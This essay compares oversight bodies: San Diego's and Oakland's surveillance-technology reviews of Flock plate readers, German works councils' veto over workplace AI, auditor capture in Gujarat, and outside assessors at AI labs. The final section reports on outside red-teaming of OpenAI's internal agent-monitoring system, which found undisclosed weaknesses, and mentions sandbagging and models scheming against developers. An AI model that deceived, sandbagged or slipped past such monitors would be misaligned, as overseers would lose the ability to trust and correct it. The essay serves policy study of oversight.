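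Alexander believed the delay was deliberate. Gloria had a motive, since he had criticized the law and said it must not "grind our city operations to a halt." But under the city charter, the council must fill any seat that has been vacant for 45 days, and it did not do so either. Its president, Sean Elo-Rivera, had voted in January against weakening the law. So hostility to oversight cannot be the whole explanation, and qualified volunteers may really have been hard to find.

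In May the police had asked the board to let them place cameras anywhere within zones of about 16 square blocks, instead of on particular poles. When the board could not meet, the police took the request to a council committee before the 90 days were up, and the committee approved it. As with the consumer bureau's acting directors, a vacancy let officials get around a safeguard that was still in the law.

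The police also used an emergency clause to put cameras at 14 sites in the Hillcrest neighborhood before the Pride festival and at nine sites downtown before Comic-Con. The clause covers danger of death or serious injury, and imminent danger of major property damage. Recent pellet-gun shootings at gay bars gave the police a reason to hurry in Hillcrest. But both events are annual, so the police could have started an ordinary review months earlier.

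### How San Diego turned off its plate readers

The board recovered, and the backlog shrank. In December 2025 the council let the police keep using 54 technologies. The following April, the board accepted 53 of them in a single vote, on the understanding that the police would carry out its recommendations. It rejected continued use of the plate readers until the police had carried out its recommendations for them (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026)). Because the board accepted 53 of 54, it is hard to argue that its members simply opposed police technology. But speakers at its April meetings wanted it to examine each tool separately and warned it not to become a rubber stamp.

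Another 24 technologies across about 11 city departments were still waiting in July 2026. In April, city staff told the board they expected to finish these by September, but in July they expected only to start by then. The amended law requires departments to submit at least one item a month, so at that minimum pace the rest could take two years. It also requires the board to rank items by their potential effect on civil rights, but the board decided that going department by department would be more efficient and put the city attorney's office first.

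Flock Safety supplied the plate readers. Its customers can search their own vehicle data and sometimes data from other places. In November 2025 the board advised the council to stop using the readers until the police improved their annual report. Among other things, the board wanted Flock to confirm in writing that it was following San Diego's rules. The council kept the readers, even though the city had already disclosed a data breach that lasted from late December 2023 to mid-January 2024.

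| Board's advice on the plate readers | Council's next decision |
|---|---|
| June 2023: reject the proposal | August 2023: approved, 6–3 |
| November 2025: stop until the police improve their report | December 2025: kept, 5–3 |
| April 2026: reject until the police meet its recommendations | June 2026: kept in the budget; November 2026: ended, 7–0 |

The council changed its mind in response to residents' fears and news about the police, rather than a new argument from the board. Councilman Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the readers several times, withdrew his support in October 2026 because residents feared that immigration agents would use the data. In November, news broke that the police had allegedly used the system to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Councilman Raul Campillo, another supporter, then turned against the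 readers (PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), which reposts a KPBS report).

Campillo's vote appeared to give opponents the six they needed to override a veto. Gloria, who had said in October that limiting the readers meant "making life easier for criminals," promised not to issue one. On November 16, with two members absent, the council ended the use of plate readers. It also voted 5–2 to withdraw its authorization for the streetlight cameras, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026).

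The law helped by requiring a yearly review, so critics did not have to persuade anyone to reopen the question. The council president only had to move up the review scheduled for December. The board's repeated objections also left a public record of what the police had been told to fix. Still, nearly three and a half years passed between the board's first recommendation and the shut-off. If the board had held a veto, the readers might never have gone up, and San Diego would have avoided the breach and the alleged misuse. The city would also have lost whatever help the readers gave in solving crimes. Nobody has weighed the harms against that benefit, so the 2023 approval is not clearly a mistake.

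### Oakland's commission and the Flock contract

Oakland's council overruled its commission within months but attached conditions. In October 2025 the Privacy Advisory Commission voted 4–2 against a $2.25 million, two-year contract with Flock. The contract covered about 290 plate readers and 40 new cameras that can turn and zoom. It also let police connect private security cameras and store everything in one online database. Two commissioners resigned. In November Hofer, by then a former chair, sued the city, alleging that the police had not followed their own rules for keeping the data from agencies outside California (Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025)).

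On November 18 the council's Public Safety Committee split 2–2 on the contract, which seemed to end the matter. Another committee then put the contract on the full council's agenda, which surprised many people, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. The council approved it 7–1 in December. Oakland had no equivalent of the conciliation boards that settle such deadlocks for German works councils.

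Before the vote, Charlene Wang and Rowena Brown added limits to the contract. Flock may not share data with agencies outside the state, and independent auditors will check compliance five times during the contract. Brown, who had voted against the contract in committee, then voted for it. The limits may have resulted more from the committee's tie than from the commission's advice, because supporters could ignore the advice but had to get past the tie.

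The limits answer part of the commission's privacy objection. Opponents worried most that federal agencies would use the data to find immigrants or people who had come to California for reproductive or gender-affirming care. A ban on sharing the data addresses that fear directly if Flock obeys it, and audits can reveal whether it does. Local News Matters reported that Mountain View, another California city, ended its Flock contract after an audit found that federal agencies could access its data without the police department's knowledge. But five audits in two years is about one every five months, so auditors may discover a leak long after someone has used the data. The limits also don't reduce the size of the network, so anyone who objects to a single searchable record of where people drive would object just as much after the amendments.

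The police made a serious case for the contract. They credited plate readers with 98 arrests and the recovery of 29 guns since July 2024. The department also had 509 officers, while a study had recommended 877. Councilmember Janani Ramachandran called herself a skeptic of Flock but thought the city needed the cameras.

The commission seldom rejects routine business. It passed all seven substantive items at its June 2026 meeting 5–0, five of them without discussion, according to the minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The items included reports on drones, thermal cameras and the police crime laboratory. The commission also endorsed the police report on plate readers, finding that the benefits outweighed the costs and that civil liberties were safe. It agreed that the police could share plate data with two other city offices to investigate illegal dumping,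 but asked them to report on whether the sharing worked.

One meeting is a small sample, and an annual report on a familiar tool should be easier to approve than a large expansion. The commission's membership had also changed, so the run of approvals might mean the remaining members were more lenient. There is also some reason for concern about the plate readers, because the commission's next agenda, in July, included allegations that two intelligence-sharing organizations had gained unauthorized access to Flock data, in breach of state law.

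### Deadlines, scope and quorum

Deadlines for everyone else involved would have sped up San Diego's reviews more than a shorter deadline for the board. The original law should have made the city list its technologies before the board began work, and the 45-day rule for filling vacancies needed someone willing to enforce it. Cutting the board's deadline from 90 days to 60 would have saved at most one of the eight months that the streetlight review took.

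The city and the board also disagreed about when the 90 days began. If the period starts when the board receives the first documents, the police can send incomplete ones and wait. If it starts only when the board is satisfied with the documents, a board that wanted to stall could keep asking questions. The city auditor, or somebody else with no stake in the project, could decide whether the documents are complete.

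Narrowing the law at the start would have prevented much of the backlog. The 54 police technologies and the 24 still waiting in July 2026 total 78, about a quarter of the original count. Exemptions probably explain much of the difference, though other departments had also put some tools through review. The board could have reviewed 78 in less than a year at the seven or eight a month that Anyanetu suggested.

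But the 2024 exemptions covered more than key cards. Elo-Rivera objected at the time to exempting analysis software, because new software can make an approved camera much more powerful. In December 2025 the police signed a contract for another Flock platform, Nova, without a review. They said it was exempt (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)), and the city attorney told the board that it was only a trial and not a surveillance technology the board needed to see. The board learned of the contract from the press. Its chair, Tim Blood, then asked that board members help decide what counts as surveillance (Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026)). Under a better rule, the board would get a short notice of every new tool and choose which ones to review in full. Reviewing key cards would then take a few minutes, and the police could not exempt a tool just by describing it differently.

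The easiest fix is to base the quorum on filled seats only. San Diego's remaining members could then have met in the summer of 2024 and commented on the Hillcrest cameras. Oakland has a similar weakness. Its quorum is five, and it had only five commissioners in June 2026, so a single absence would have postponed all seven items. The drawback of counting only filled seats is that a few people would speak for the whole board, and a mayor could shape its views by choosing which seats to fill.

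In San Diego, a project can go to the council even if the board gives no opinion, so a mayor who wants the project has no reason to hurry appointments to the board. If projects needed the board's opinion to proceed, Mayor Gloria would have had to fill the seats to get his cameras. But members could then block a project by staying away, unless the city also lowered the quorum.

None of these changes would have made the council follow the advice it received, but a veto with an override might have. Suppose the council had needed two-thirds of its members, six of nine in San Diego, to override the board's objection. The 6–3 vote of August 2023 would still have approved the plate readers, and Oakland's 7–1 vote would also have been enough. But the 5–3 vote of December 2025 would have failed, and San Diego would have turned its readers off 11 months earlier, unless some members had voted differently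 under the stricter rule.

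## German works councils and AI at work

Unlike San Diego's privacy board, which could only delay the police, a German works council can stop an employer from using many kinds of AI system until the two sides agree or a conciliation board decides, and the courts will enforce this. A works council is a committee that employees elect to represent them, separate from the trade unions, although many council members belong to one. Any workplace with at least five permanent employees can have a council, but most small ones do not. In 2016, 9 percent of eligible workplaces had one, according to *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2018). These workplaces were mostly large, so they employed 43 percent of workers in western Germany and 34 percent in the east.

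Council members are not necessarily skeptical of AI. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports on the Weizenbaum Institute's surveys of 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, all of which had a works council. About 62 percent of the council members interviewed thought AI raised productivity, compared with 76 percent of managers. But 40 percent of council members in 2025 rated employees' acceptance of AI as high, compared with 25 percent of managers.

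A council differs from management mainly in whose interests it represents. It may agree that a scheduling system works well and still object because the system shows supervisors how long each person was away from their desk. In Che and Kartik's terms, the two sides differ more in their preferences than in their beliefs, so a successful trial may not end the disagreement. But council members also have a stake in the company's success, since their own jobs depend on it.

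### What triggers the veto

The veto comes from section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, which covers technical devices that monitor employees' behavior or performance. The law firm Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) explains that a device only has to be objectively capable of monitoring, even if the employer does not intend to use it that way. An AI assistant on company computers can easily meet this test, because the employer can see who used it, when and how often.

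The employer then needs the council's agreement before using the system. The two sides usually write a works agreement, a contract that binds the employer and applies directly to every employee it covers. *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), from another law firm, Covington, states that a newly elected council can also demand a say over a system that was running before the council existed.

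If the employer goes ahead without agreement, the council can ask a labor court for an injunction that blocks the launch or suspends a system already in use. The employer's decision may also have no legal force until the council consents or a conciliation board rules. A court could find, for example, that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. By contrast, Axon faced no legal penalty when it broke its written promise to consult its ethics board.

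Other sections of the law give councils weaker or narrower powers, and one system can fall under several of them.

| AI system | Council's power |
|---|---|
| Company software that can record how each employee works | Veto, under no. 6 |
| A tool that selects employees for layoffs | Veto over the selection guidelines |
| A system that changes how people do their jobs | Consultation before launch |
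| A high-risk system under the European Union's AI Act | Information before use |

None of these powers covers harm to customers or the public. For example, a council at a company that makes targeting software could not block the sale of software that mistakes a school bus for a tank, though it could block a system that timed the engineers' work.

### How a conciliation board breaks a deadlock

When talks fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation board. Under section 76 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer and the council appoint equal numbers of members and agree on an impartial chair. If they cannot agree, the labor court picks one. The members first vote without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the matter further and vote again, with the chair voting too. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement, though either side can ask a court to find that the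 board exceeded its discretion.

This override is unusual because the deciding vote belongs to a neutral chair. The San Diego city council members who overrode the city's privacy board also answered for its crime rate and budget. A conciliation chair has no such stake and must weigh the needs of the business against those of the employees, so extreme positions are risky for both sides. If an employer wants to record every pause each call-center worker takes, and the works council wants no recording at all, the chair might allow figures for whole teams but not for individuals. A works council that hoped to stop the project could delay it, but would then have to persuade the chair.

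The delay gives the council bargaining power, and the employer also has to pay for the board. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, note that councils' legal powers in some areas encourage employers to cooperate in others where councils have none. A council might accept a monitoring system in return for a promise of no layoffs. The council wants the deal, so it wants some version of the project to survive and is not sabotaging it. But its consent is weak evidence that the system is harmless, because it may have disliked the system and accepted it to get something it wanted more.

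### The right to an expert

Works councils depend heavily on the employer for information, which is one way they can be captured. *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (Brenscheidt, 2026), a guide for personnel executives, concedes that councils often receive only high-level descriptions that do not make a system's risks clear. Sometimes even the employer does not know how a supplier's product reaches its decisions.

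Since 2021 the law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI, so the council no longer has to prove that it needs one, and the employer pays. As Orrick points out, the two sides still have to agree on bringing in the expert, and a reluctant employer can dispute the choice of expert and the cost. *Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) therefore goes too far in saying that the council does not need management's permission.

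In Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's surveys, only 16 percent of councils had used the right in 2024 and 17 percent in 2025. Because the right applies only if a system is AI, councils and management can also dispute what counts as AI. The share of council members who reported such disputes rose from 22 to 28 percent. More council members felt informed by management, though still a minority. In 2025, 37 percent of those in companies that used AI said that management had told them enough to understand it, up from 25 percent.

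### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

In early 2024 the Hamburg Labor Court decided a case about an employer that encouraged its staff to use ChatGPT if they wished. The employer published guidelines and a manual, and employees used ChatGPT through their web browsers. The group works council, which represents employees across a group of companies, argued that the employer should have obtained the council's agreement first.

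The court disagreed. The employer had not installed ChatGPT on its own devices, and employees used private accounts, so the employer could not see what they did there. It could trace their browser histories, which would normally fall under no. 6, but it already had an agreement with the council on browsers. The employer also asked employees to label work they had produced with AI, but the court did not count this as technical monitoring because the information came from the employees, not the tool. The court also rejected the arguments that the guidelines regulated employees' conduct and that AI endangered their health.

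The ruling came from a lower court on an urgent application, and Orrick warns that small differences in the facts could change the result. If the employer had supplied the accounts, it could probably have seen who was using ChatGPT and would have needed the council's consent.

The distinction makes sense for a law about monitoring, but it gives employers that want to avoid negotiations a reason to steer staff toward private accounts, where employers have less control over the company data staff type in. Because the veto depends on what the employer can see, it may not apply to tools that are risky for other reasons.

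### Whether councils hold technology back

Genz and colleagues used a 2016 survey of German workplaces to test whether councils hold back digital technology. They compared workplaces of similar size, industry and workforce, among other things, in a sample of 3,529 that saw some use for digital technology. Those with councils rated their equipment lower, at 5.8 on a 10-point scale compared with 6.1 for those without. Before these adjustments, workplaces with councils looked better equipped, but they were also larger.

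This is a small difference in a subjective rating. It was close to zero in workplaces with more than 500 employees, though the sample had only 173 of those. Councils also didn't seem to stop managers from thinking about digital technology, since there was no reliable difference in how intensively workplaces with and without councils had considered it.

The pattern changed where the work was physically hard. In workplaces where nobody did such work, the rating was 5.9 with a council and 6.3 without. Where everybody did, it was 5.7 with a council and 5.6 without. Councils may welcome machines that reduce physical strain. But only 46 workplaces in the sample had everybody doing physically hard work, and the exception was no longer statistically significant after the researchers reweighted the data to make workplaces with and without councils more alike.

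Genz and colleagues do not draw causal conclusions. Employees often form a council when they fear for their jobs, and a company in trouble may also put off buying equipment. The pattern held when the researchers counted only councils that had existed before 1996, so recent digital plans probably did not cause it. But they could not rule out that other differences between workplaces with and without councils explain it.

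Findeisen and colleagues studied industrial robots using records of 17,721 production workers in 718 plants. They compared workers in plants that got their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with similar workers in plants that had none, separately for plants with and without councils. The arrival of robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs at plants with councils, but no more likely to at plants without them. Workers in routine manual jobs also earned about 3.5 percent more relative to those in plants without councils, because they avoided pay cuts. The effect on job security disappeared where replacement workers were hard to find, since employers there already had good reason to keep their staff.

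These results come closer to showing cause and effect, because the researchers followed the same people before and after the robots arrived. The researchers still have to assume that nothing else that happened at the same time affected the two kinds of plant differently.

Findeisen and colleagues also conclude that councils do not hinder the adoption of robots, but their evidence for this is weaker. Among 11,888 plants, those with councils were about 0.4 percentage points less likely to start using robots. The margin of error runs from 1.2 points less likely to 0.4 points more likely. Only 1.6 percent of the plants adopted robots, so a drop of 1.2 points would be a large effect. The data therefore neither show nor rule out that councils hinder adoption.

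Among plants that did adopt robots, those with councils bought more of the large, powerful kind that works behind a fence. These plants were also about 30 percent more productive afterwards, and trained a larger share of their workers while introducing the robots. If a council makes layoffs harder, a company may buy robots only when the gain is large. But these are simple comparisons between plants, and better-run companies may be more likely to have both good robots and a council.

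Both studies can be right. A robot behind a fence collects little information about individuals, while much office software records what each person does, so the monitoring veto matters more for software. Neither study is about today's AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project that runs until 2028, describes the effect of worker representation on companies' use of AI as "largely unstudied."

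The Weizenbaum surveys cover AI, but all the companies surveyed have works councils. The surveys can therefore compare companies that involve their councils with those that do not, but cannot show what difference having a council makes. According to heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, there were fewer reports that AI had made work more intense where managers involved the council from the start. This finding comes from interviews with managers and council members at more than 230 companies, but the article gives no figure for the difference. Early involvement may have led to better systems, but considerate managers may also be more likely both to consult the council and to avoid overworking people.

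### Deutsche Telekom's agreement

Deutsche Telekom, the former state telephone company, signed an "AI Manifesto" with its group works council in October 2022. Until then the council had negotiated a separate agreement for each new digital tool, which took too long as the number of tools grew. Now a general agreement on information technology covers every system, and the two sides negotiate only over those that need different rules.

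Management starts the process by telling the council about a planned system as early as possible. The two sides draw up a profile of what the system does and what data it uses. A joint group of experts helps develop the standards for assessing risk, and the system gets one of five ratings.

| Level | Possible harm to employees | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | The general agreement applies and the profile is closed |
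| 2 | Some, such as less freedom to make decisions | Management assesses the risks; parts of the agreement may need renegotiation |
| 3 and 4 | Regular or significant, such as sensors that track behavior | Approval in advance, or a ban if necessary |
| 5 | Unacceptable, such as monitoring that affects pay | The council refuses, unless an evaluation rules out the monitoring |

An AI tool for Telekom's call centers that only found the right page in a manual would probably be at level 1, and staff could start using it without new negotiations. If the tool scored every call and the scores affected pay, it would be at level 5. If it judged employees' moods from their voices, the manifesto would forbid it. Under the manifesto, only people may make personnel decisions with legal effects. The council can also demand an extra check if it suspects that a system is being misused. This matters because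 an AI system can change after its approval.

Management gets faster decisions, and the council no longer has to prove its right to a say each time. Sorting systems this way spares Telekom a backlog like San Diego's, where minor tools waited in the same queue as license plate readers.

Council members told Haipeter and colleagues that they had rarely needed their veto, and that when they did use it, the cause was often a misunderstanding. A rarely used veto can still matter, because managers who know about it can design systems that will pass, as in Romer and Rosenthal's bargaining model. But council members have a reason to speak well of an agreement they negotiated, and Haipeter and colleagues worked closely with them. The researchers also note that the new rules were still in a learning phase a year after the signing.

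### When councils gain influence

Telekom is far from typical. Almost 80 percent of its workforce belongs to a union, and its group works council has 27 members and a committee for information technology. Telekom also develops AI itself, so the council can influence a system while engineers are still building it. A council whose employer buys a finished product has less to negotiate about.

Haipeter and colleagues compare Telekom with two other technology companies. IBM's German business reached an agreement on AI in 2020, after council members, personnel staff and company specialists had learned about the technology together in workshops. Siemens had no general agreement on AI by 2023. Its council had secured data protection guidelines and short descriptions of each AI application, but it still reacted to systems after they were introduced. All three councils had the same veto, but managers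 at Telekom and IBM were willing to negotiate general rules, and both companies worked out those rules before the next system arrived.

Councils in smaller companies often lack the time and technical knowledge to do this. Haipeter and colleagues describe a project by the metalworkers' union, IG Metall, that gave councils outside consultants and up to ten workshops each. Nearly 100 companies took part, but only about 20 of them reached agreements, mostly about the council's right to participate in digital projects.

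The surveys by Krzywdzinski and Wotschack show a similar divide. In 2025, 53 percent of councils said they were involved in introducing new technology, but only 35 percent in planning it, when the main design decisions are made. Many of the others have to fight repeatedly for rights they already have by law. Agreements specifically about AI are spreading from a very low base. Four companies reported having one in 2024, and 31 did in 2025. Part of that rise could be due to a different mix of companies, but the number also grew from 2 to 12 among the 160 companies that took part in both years.

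A works council's veto is also weak if the employer can easily move the work elsewhere. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) compared negotiations over AI on several continents and found that workers had more influence where laws, contracts or scarce skills discouraged employers from outsourcing jobs, where workers had strong collective representation, and where unions also defended people in less secure jobs. If a company can send its call-center work to a contractor without a council, a veto over the software in its own call center gives the council little power. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem in 2023, when their staff threatened to leave and continue their work at Microsoft.

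### Delay and breadth

Employers complain that the veto covers too much. Brenscheidt argues that the courts read "capable" of monitoring so loosely that the law covers AI systems whatever the employer's purpose. The complaint has some merit, because most business software keeps records of its users, so the test does little to distinguish a translation tool from a system that ranks employees.

Their other complaint is that co-determination, the German term for this kind of shared decision, is too slow. Brenscheidt writes that AI moves at the pace of software while co-determination "moves at the pace ..." One system can require parallel talks on data protection, training and performance reviews, and the talks may never end if every retrained model counts as a new system.

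Martin Krzywdzinski, who co-wrote the Weizenbaum study, accepts that consultation can slow a launch, but he told heise online that the lost time is a worthwhile investment in a company's social stability. That is hard to judge because neither he nor Brenscheidt says how long the delays usually are. Brenscheidt's advice suggests that employers cause some of the delay. He recommends involving labor relations staff before the company decides to buy a system, and reports that companies that brief their councils early have shorter negotiations. Most councils in the Weizenbaum survey had no part in planning.

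The law may soon change. According to Covington, Germany's governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster to introduce AI at work while respecting councils' rights, and expects employers' associations and unions to propose how. In September 2026 employers called for faster and more limited council involvement in certain cases, to let them act more freely in crises and reorganizations (*Arbeitgeber* (2026)). IG Metall replied that councils protect employees' health and rights and should become stronger (Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026)). *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that by December the two sides had agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities, but not on the role of co-determination.

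Some changes could address the employers' complaints without removing the veto. Deadlines for choosing the conciliation chair and reaching a decision would limit delay and make it less useful as a bargaining tactic. Brenscheidt suggests that agreements should require new talks for major changes to a system but only a notice for minor updates. National standards for common tools would spare councils from each negotiating the same points. Ernesto Klengel, who directs a labor law institute linked to the unions, also considers standards above the company level essential in the medium term (Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*).

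Exempting low-risk systems would narrow the veto most, but if the employer alone decides which systems are low-risk, it can exempt one by describing it as harmless, as San Diego's police did with Flock's Nova platform. To address this, Telekom had management and the council agree on the categories before either knew which system would come up next.

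## Outside testers and auditors

A German works council can bring in an expert to assess an AI system, but the employer pays and has to agree to the choice. Outsiders who test AI models often depend on the developer even more. The developer may choose them, pay them, decide what they see and edit what they publish, and it can use any of these powers to get a milder verdict.

Skeptical reviewers might resist this pressure better than others. It may also be possible to remove the pressure and keep the same reviewers, as researchers tried in India.

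### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat makes many industrial plants hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, whose readings went to the state regulator. An auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers changed these terms for a random half of 473 plants.

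Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not reward or punish its auditor. A separate team repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept the usual system.

Under the usual system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. The new rules made auditors about 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a plant. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules were more truthful under the new ones.

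The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. An auditor could not close a plant, but the regulator could. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, so honest reporting gave those plants a reason to clean up.

Better incentives therefore greatly reduced capture without anyone having to recruit auditors who disliked industry. That weakens the case for skeptics where money is the main cause of capture. Duflo and colleagues did not test skeptical auditors. Such auditors might have reported honestly even under the old rules, but plants that chose their own auditors would have been unlikely to hire them. The plants also got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate their effects.

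An AI company would be harder to audit this way. A second team can put another probe in the same chimney, but two competent researchers may use quite different tests for whether a model would deceive its developers, and may honestly disagree. Gujarat also had legal limits, a regulator that could enforce them, and enough auditors for a lottery. Few groups can assess the most advanced AI models, and developers would be reluctant to open their systems to whichever group a lottery picked.

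### METR's three weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI runs a system that monitors the AI agents working inside the company and flags signs that they are acting against the company's intentions. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, it let two outside researchers test this system, one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the exercise.

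The two could read OpenAI's internal code and documents, as well as the monitor's instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and had an escort on site, according to Constantin (2026) in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*.

Outside testers usually see much less. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that most can only send a model questions and read its answers. When METR tested OpenAI's earlier o3 model, it warned that its methods could not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. Even a determined skeptic with that little access would have had the same problem.

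OpenAI controlled what others could read. The researchers wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's research and security staff. The leaders of METR and Redwood, the researchers' employers, received a 38-page version that OpenAI had redacted. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR had agreed in advance to publish only a brief account, from which OpenAI could remove anything it considered confidential or sensitive "in its sole discretion." METR needed OpenAI's consent to describe the redactions. It endorses every finding in the public account, but readers cannot tell how important the missing findings are.

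The researchers found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI told METR it had since fixed all those affecting its working safeguards and greatly expanded what the system was meant to cover. METR has not checked either claim. A week after METR published its account, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a system with several layers of automated review and a team of people to respond to alerts.

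OpenAI allowed the test voluntarily, and METR presented it as a trial of giving outsiders deep access, not as a way to inform the public. The test seems to have worked well for finding faults for OpenAI to fix. It is much less useful to the public, because OpenAI decided how much to reveal about its mistakes and is the only source for the claim that it has fixed them.

METR has worked on better terms. In February and March 2026, it assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could approve which confidential evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. In the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR could also state that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. Companies can allow such a statement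 without revealing any secrets, and readers can learn from it whether the redactions matter.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements that let METR and three other groups work inside the company. The others are Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

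Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and review some of OpenAI's own safety tests. OpenAI must approve each person and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

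Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI has not released. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions affected its conclusions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

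Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation rule still gives OpenAI considerable control over testimony from its staff. They may already be more guarded since the company fired three safety researchers in October.

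A tester's right to describe its limits is useful only if readers act on what it says. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models could act against users. Such a finding should count against a release, just as a missing test should count as a failed one, but no rule requires OpenAI to treat it that way.

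Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose credible groups. He also points out that Sam Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. Former OpenAI safety researchers called the conditions unacceptable.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Refusing a fee removes one source of capture. But Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that gives Transluce broader access, and they have not settled the details. A group that studies advanced models needs access to them more than it needs any single fee, so hoping to be invited back can put the same pressure on it that hoping for repeat business put on Gujarat's auditors.

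Goodfire's position is more awkward. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but other assessors may notice that the company they are examining could make them rich. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could reduce this temptation if they are strict enough.

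### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

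The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

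A company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit, which is an odd order for the deadlines. This could be harmless, or even helpful if the auditor pushes for stricter standards. But the company sets those standards itself. In Gujarat the law set the limit, so the worst a plant could do was lie about meeting it. An AI company that sets its own limit can choose one it already meets and then pass an honest audit.

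The four layers do not let the internal team or the auditor stop a release. The board committee comes closest because it is supposed to ensure that the company fixes problems, but the accord does not require the company to fix them before releasing a model. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but it already had that power before the accord. At the other companies, a committee could stop a release only if its board had given it that authority. No government body fills the regulator's role either. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

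The companies also hire the auditors, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system.

| Review | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who receives the full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | The regulator |
| Gujarat, new rules | A lottery | A central pool | The regulator |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI and Transluce agree; OpenAI approves the staff | No fee; OpenAI covers costs | OpenAI's safety committee |
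| Auditors under the accord | The company | The company | A committee of the company's board |

The accord's auditors may behave better than Gujarat's did, because a well-known firm has a reputation to protect and the AI companies are under far more public scrutiny than a dye factory. But Gujarat's auditors also had something to lose, and most still reported what their clients wanted. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI reviews and would profit from stricter requirements, but her question is fair. Repeat checks were part of the package that worked in Gujarat, and none of the accord's four layers provides for them.

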